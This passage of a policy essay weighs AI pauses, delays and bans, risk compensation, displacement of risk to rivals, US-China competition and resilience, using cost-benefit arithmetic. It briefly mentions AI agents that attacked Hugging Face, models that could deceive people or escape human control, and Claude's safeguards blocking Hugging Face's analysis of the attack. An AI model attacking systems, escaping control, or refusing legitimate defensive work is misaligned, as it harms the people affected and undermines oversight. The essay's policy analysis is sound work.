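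These measures should sacrifice far fewer benefits than a general delay of the same length. Customers such as hospitals and laboratories keep the existing Claude models, and the 14-day rule restricts only work on more capable successors. Even if the six-week delay postponed superintelligence by its full length, the loss could not exceed about 7 million lives, and it would be far smaller if staff made up some of the time or another company built superintelligence first.

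Waiting periods can add up, however. If superintelligence were five generations away and each generation required a 90-day wait, the total would be 450 days. At current death rates, that delay could in the worst case lead to the deaths of 0.9% of humanity, ten times as many as the training delay. A wait during which nobody learns anything useful is therefore hard to justify.

Nobody has estimated how much these measures reduce the risk of extinction. Fixing 18,000 security problems is a real result, but it is hard to convert into percentage points of risk. The measures are also weaker than what Amodei wants for the industry, since 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposes. The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports that he presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

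In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. In a critique of the essay, Mowshowitz says that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can do this safely, and asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country joined it. The answer matters because such a pause would remove the objection about authoritarian states, while the objection about benefits applies to any long delay, including a slow pace of development.

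### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a much longer delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a future in which governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction.

The Japanese technology site ITmedia explains that in this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models for a time, while people go on using the existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, most of the world's governments allow AI to become as capable as the best human experts, but no more. By 2035 AI does about 85% of all work and the economy roughly doubles each year. The governments keep that limit until 2039 while researchers learn how to train honest AI and verify that it is safe, and they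 allow superintelligence only after that.

ITmedia reports that the plan's authors put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%. At the current death rate, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of humanity, would die during a ten-year delay. They would have survived only if the earlier launch had gone well, so the delay breaks even if it lowers a 10% risk to about 3%, or a 30% risk to about 24%. With Bostrom's constant death rate, the delay would have to lower a 30% risk to about 11% to break even. If the risk started at 10% or 20%, the delay could not break even, even by removing all of it.

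That calculation assumes that people get no medical benefit from AI until 2040, which overstates the benefits lost under the plan. Thousands of AI systems as good as the best human scientists might find many of the same cures during the 2030s. If they prevented half of the deaths that superintelligence would have, the delay would need to lower a 10% risk only to about 6.5%. A limit that high loses much less of the benefit than a ban on general agents would, but it also leaves more of the danger, because such systems could still deceive people or help them make weapons.

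A columnist goes further in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, arguing that even if frontier development stopped today, existing models could support years of innovation and growth once companies had built enough data centres. This is plausible, since businesses usually take years to make full use of a new technology, and existing models already design proteins for drug research. But it doesn't show that existing models would help cure as many people as better ones. The plan's forecast of 100% yearly growth needs even more caution, because it would make the economy 32 times larger in five years, and no large economy has ever grown nearly that fast.

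Plan A might also last longer than its title suggests. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers still didn't know how to make AI safe. That protects people from a launch that goes ahead on schedule even though AI isn't safe, but it also removes the time limit that would stop a precaution from sacrificing everything else. A compromise would be to set review dates in advance and require anyone who wanted another delay to show how much safer the last one had made the launch.

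The plan relies on an international agreement, which may not come in time. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepts that it may be good to start with rules in one country. Those rules would control when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability.

### A complete ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling for a global treaty to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure it needs and research into better AI algorithms. As Bostrom describes their proposal, the treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

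Yudkowsky and Soares regard extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. If the risk were 99% and waiting never reduced it, nobody should ever launch even under Bostrom's simplest model, which favors launching only if the risk is below 97%. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, his formula would give a delay of about 16 years, and if it fell by only 1% a year, about 35 years. So a person who shared Bostrom's concern for people alive today but believed Yudkowsky and Soares about the danger would support a longer delay than Plan A's.

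A ban loses the most benefits if its supporters are wrong about the danger. After 100 years, nearly everyone alive today would have died without whatever superintelligence could have given them, and a ban on better algorithms would also stop much of the weaker AI that Plan A would use in the meantime. Later generations could still benefit if they lifted the ban, but people alive now would keep little more than the benefits of the AI they already have. Anyone who defends the ban for the sake of people alive now therefore has to show that the danger is very large and that a shorter delay would not remove enough of it.

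## Checking whether the measure lowers risk once people respond

People change their behavior in response to safety measures, but every estimate so far of how much risk a measure removes has assumed that they don't. A driver may speed up in a safer car, a company may build a more powerful model because its safeguards seem to work, and customers may move to a competitor that takes fewer precautions. These responses can cancel part of the reduction in risk, and occasionally they leave the risk higher than it was before the measure.

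### Safer cars and faster drivers

Risk compensation is the tendency to behave less carefully once a safety measure is in place. The best-known evidence comes from car safety rules in the United States. The government issued its first rules in 1966, requiring seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman looked for this benefit and found none. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians were dying and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman concluded that better-protected drivers drove more recklessly, and that this cancelled almost all of the benefit.

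Later studies mostly found a much smaller response. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. Cars built to the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman had found. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the safety devices saved far more lives than were lost to it.

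Seat-belt laws are a good test because American states adopted them at different times. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) compared states from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5–9% fall in deaths among people in cars. Most of the estimates show no increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but a few show one, mainly when larger states are given more weight.

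Peltzman now calls his study a "primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response in particular cases.

The size of the offset does seem to vary. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, of whom 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. But the sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers also found that careful drivers were more likely to buy the devices, so a simple comparison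 of cars with and without airbags would overstate the airbag's benefit.

Motor racing is the clearest case of people fully offsetting a safety measure by taking more risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safer cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Racing drivers win by going faster, so they have more reason than commuters to use extra protection to drive faster. Companies competing to release the most capable AI model are in a position more like that of racing drivers.

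A simple correction allows for this response:

actual reduction = expected reduction × (1 − offset).

The measure in the worked example was expected to cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and it needed a cut of only 0.05 percentage points to break even. It would therefore still be worth taking if changes in people's behaviour offset less than 95% of the expected reduction. A measure that only just passes the cost-benefit test could fail it after even a small offset, and an offset above 100% would raise the risk.

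Drivers who respond to a safety measure by going faster trade some of the added safety for an earlier arrival, but pedestrians bear part of the danger. Similarly, a company that installs a monitoring system and then lets its models work with less supervision gains the extra output, while the public bears the extra risk. Anyone who proposes such a system should therefore record how much autonomy the models have before installation and check again afterwards. Removing a hazard altogether, as a waterworks does when it replaces chlorine gas with bleach, leaves people less room to offset the safety gain by taking more risks.

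### When a safeguard postpones the failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that some AI safety measures could make a disaster worse even if nobody becomes careless. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher and then fall from a height that could kill her.

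Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. Sooner or later an AI system will have a safety failure, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.
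5. So people shouldn't provide AI safety measures.

Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilizing surgical instruments or checking aircraft, because a clean scalpel, for example, doesn't become more dangerous with each operation.

The third premise is realistic in some cases. Anthropic's block on nearly all biology questions, for instance, let it release Fable 5 sooner, by weeks or months.

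The argument also requires that an early disaster would lead people to prevent a later, worse one. Suppose that without a safeguard an AI system fails this year and kills 10,000 people. With the safeguard, it fails three years later, when it is more powerful, and kills a million. If the early disaster would have led people to prevent the later one, the safeguard results in 990,000 more deaths. If people would have carried on as before, both disasters happen without the safeguard and only the second happens with it, so the safeguard saves 10,000 lives.

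Let w be the chance that the early disaster would serve as a warning and prevent the later one, and q the chance that the safeguard prevents the later one by itself. The expected deaths are

- without the safeguard: 10,000 + (1 − w) × 1,000,000
- with the safeguard: (1 − q) × 1,000,000.

The safeguard saves lives on average if q is greater than w minus one percentage point. If failure is certain whatever anyone does, q is zero, and the safeguard does harm on average if the warning has more than a 1% chance of working. Because that threshold is low, anyone who accepts the first premise will find the argument hard to dismiss.

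Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to accept it. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Near-perfect safety also becomes increasingly hard to achieve because it requires precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard, while causing damage does not. And even if AI helps defenders as much as attackers, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a single moment when attackers have the advantage may be enough to cause disaster.

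These reasons show that safety will never be perfect, but that doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10% this year and halves every year, the yearly chance never reaches zero, yet the total chance over all future years is only about 19%. If the yearly chance instead stays at 1%, the total is 63% after one century and over 99% after five centuries. The first premise therefore requires a floor on the yearly risk. Human fallibility might create such a floor, but Cappelen and colleagues don't show how high it is.

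They also consider the reply that people learn from failures. They answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This answer creates a difficulty for their own argument, which then also counts against any better safeguards people learn to build from an early disaster. If people learn nothing from the disaster, it only adds to the deaths. The early disaster helps most if it persuades people to stop, and they could in principle stop without it.

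A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, objects that the paper overlooks pausing, the main measure many people worried about AI want. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so the third premise does not hold for a pause. Cappelen and colleagues could agree, since they say their argument might support a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.

An incident can also serve as a warning without killing anyone. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the attack helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. Deliberate tests can produce similar warnings before a disaster, but these help only if companies act on them.

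Other measures limit the damage when something fails. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, such as antiviral drugs, unless the measures encourage people to develop powerful AI faster. Their example is handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab when she slips. She climbs higher, but a fall may hurt her less. Vaccines and better protective equipment similarly help people even after a model's safeguards fail.

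To find out whether a safeguard postpones a worse failure, one can ask what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released the same model anyway, the safeguard reduces the danger. If the developer would have waited, the fair comparison is between releasing the model with the safeguard and waiting.

### Moving the danger to a less careful developer

A measure can work perfectly for the company that adopts it and still fail because the activity moves elsewhere. Suppose one company's AI model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a safeguard would cut this to 1%. A careless competitor's model carries a 5% risk. If the risk from each model is proportional to its use, and a fraction f of the customers leaves because of the safeguard, those customers and the ones who stay together create a risk of

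(1 − f) × 1% + f × 5%.

The risk is back to 2% once a quarter of the customers have left. A classifier that wrongly refuses one request in 2,000 is unlikely to drive away that many. Slowing development could, because a company that falls behind may lose most of its customers. Many Americans also fear that slowing down would lose their country its lead to China.

Sources disagree about the size of that lead. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) reports that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, and suggests that a country catching up has little reason to slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at about six and a half months. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

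A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates what would happen to this lead if American companies slowed down. It puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 months behind without the advantages of following American companies closely. Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. They also buy training data after it has become cheaper, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

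The estimate starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation recovers about half of this. ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown:

| American policy | Probable effect on the lead |
|---|---|
| Limit computing power, or the use of AI to do AI research | Shrinks, but probably doesn't disappear |
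| Keep finished models back for longer before release | Stays about the same, and might grow |

If an American company holds a model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies must also wait six months longer to learn from it. Limits on computing power would shorten the American lead only modestly, because each further gain in capability takes several times as much computing. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

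These figures are rough, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence about distillation is scarce. It is also easy to count the same months twice. Anthropic says its new defences may have cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90–99%. If the defences keep working, the American lead should grow, but Chinese companies would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

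New American limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could add to the lead. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented computers abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power. A rule issued in November 2026 restricts such rentals, though it is unclear whether the government will enforce it. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that the president of the Chinese company Tencent has said training of its models will slow.

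ChinaTalk's estimates therefore support an American slowdown of some months without an agreement with China, but not one of ten years, which would outlast even a 14-month lead.

People may never agree that the lead is large enough. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States must be before it can slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead is always better. Munthe describes a similar problem with precautions that never end, and his remedy also applies to a race that never ends. A government could decide in advance to slow development once the lead exceeds, say, nine months, and to speed up again if it falls below four.

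### What a developer owes when others won't comply

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing the whole field. They didn't ask for an immediate pause. The signatories, who later numbered more than 1,300, include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

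The signatories don't all want the same thing, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

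Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they cooperated. The comparison may not fit exactly, because a catastrophe would also kill the people who won the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that share the danger their race creates. The firms race forever if the danger is low but not if it is high. They find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide what their AI can do, so independent inspection could help even companies that want to slow down.

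Pressure can also make a losing competitor take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. A company that pulls ahead might therefore make its rivals less careful, which weakens the common argument that the most responsible company should stay in the lead.

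A developer's duty to take a precaution depends on how much the precaution achieves when other developers do nothing. Some precautions work even then, because they remove a danger that the developer's own model creates. Examples are securing the model against theft and preventing it from escaping human control. A careless rival adds a second danger without reducing the first, so the developer should take these precautions even if no one else does.

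The judge Learned Hand took a similar view in 1932, when he held the owners of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand said that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

Other precautions work only if nearly everyone takes them. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can help someone make a biological weapon. If only one company blocks such requests, attackers will use the other's model. A safeguard at one company achieves little until its rival adds one too, so each company's duty to add one is weaker while the other has none. But each should still be ready to add one, because its own lack of a safeguard may be the other's excuse.

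80,000 Hours (2026) reports that since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. This makes some sense for misuse if the competitor's model is as dangerous, but not for loss of control, because one escaped system doesn't make a second one harmless.

The hardest case is when one company slows down alone. 80,000 Hours notes that when AI does much of the research, a company that pauses for a month may fall more than a month behind. Even so, OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. Short delays are evidently possible, and a company that can delay without falling too far behind should do so if it removes enough risk. A long delay could let a more dangerous developer take the lead,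 in which case the people at risk would have no reason to demand it.

Companies have an interest in believing that their rivals are worse. Häggström's taxi driver couldn't excuse jumping over the drawbridge by saying that the next driver would have jumped faster. The AI case is somewhat different because a catastrophe would kill the same people whoever caused it, so a safer developer that took a reckless one's place could reduce everyone's risk. But that depends on the reckless developer falling back, and if both go ahead, the supposedly safer company has added a second danger.

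A company that can't usefully act alone still has a duty to help make joint action possible, which requires little of it. It can publicly promise to slow down if its main rivals do, let inspectors check that it keeps the promise, and support laws that bind everyone. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes a scheme for joint pauses, cites an earlier survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that companies should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws asked companies to set up a pacing agreement immediately. A company's best excuse for not slowing down is that its rivals won't, and it loses that excuse if it opposes every rule that would make them.

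### Common rules and the companies they favour

Rules that apply to every company may still help some more than others. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect large AI companies, including Anthropic. These companies lose enormous sums on training because they fear competitors will overtake them. If everyone had to slow down, they could spend less and keep their customers, while new companies would struggle to meet the rules.

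Safety rules can burden newcomers more than established companies. An audit that costs $10 million takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. Requiring such an audit could therefore drive out a small competitor without making the large companies much safer. California and New York partly avoid this by placing their heaviest duties on large developers. But a new company could still build a dangerous model, so an exemption should depend on what the model can do as well as on the company's size.

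The magazine also worries that rules could harm open-weight models, which are cheaper competitors to Anthropic's. It reports that Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse the attack on its systems because Claude's safeguards blocked the work. A rule that eliminated such models would take a useful tool away from defenders. According to Willison, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. That answers only part of the criticism, because a rule can harm open models without banning them.

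A rule can be necessary even if a company profits from it. Laws that require smoke alarms benefit the companies that make them, and the alarms save lives. But officials shouldn't rely on a company's own estimate of the danger when it profits from the rule, or on an evaluator that it pays. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. Governments could instead charge developers a fee and choose the evaluators themselves.

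Competition law limits what companies can arrange without the government. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, so an agreement to delay releasing new models might be illegal even if its purpose is safety. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption for some conversations about safety. The American Conservative compares his proposal to what the government did in the 1930s, when it helped industries form cartels that kept prices high.

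A well-drafted exemption could reduce that danger by letting companies share test results and agree to pause when they find a specified hazard, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or customers. It could also expire after a year or two unless officials renewed it. Companies wouldn't need an exemption to obey a law that set the pace for all of them, and American law generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a law.

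### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rely much less on controlling developers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists their four kinds of policy: protecting democratic institutions and civil society, building the technical and political capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people stay in control of it.

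Their later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts this with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so if that fails, nothing else stops an attack. Suppose the chokepoint stops 90% of attacks, while three separate defences, such as DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccines, each stop 60% of the attacks that reach them. Together the three stop about 94% (1 − 0.4³), and if one fails completely, the other two still stop 84%. The advantage shrinks if the same weakness can defeat all three.

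Resilience also handles displacement well. A vaccine protects people from an engineered germ whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Resilience also limits the damage from a failure, which weakens the second premise of Cappelen and colleagues' argument. But it can still lead to risk compensation, since a government with good defences may feel free to allow more dangerous AI.

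According to Downes, Kapoor objects that extraordinary restrictions respond to harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated, limit the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. The last two objections are good reasons to keep restrictions narrow and to pass them as ordinary laws. The first is much weaker when the harm is extinction, and so is More's rule of putting proven threats first.

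The prediction of slow change is also less reassuring for some dangers than for others. In a version of the first essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Hospitals and banks adopt new technology slowly, partly because of safety rules, but a criminal has no such rules to follow and can use a new model the day it appears. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for society to adopt them either.

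Resilience is weakest against an AI system that people can't stop, since the system might attack the defences themselves. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) recommends a broad set of defences, including work on aligning AI with human aims, with resilience at the centre because people have neglected it most. One reason for the neglect is that resilience needs action from hospitals, software companies, local governments and many others, while a restriction on AI needs action from only a few developers. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments that put off this work may later have to adopt more burdensome and less effective restrictions.
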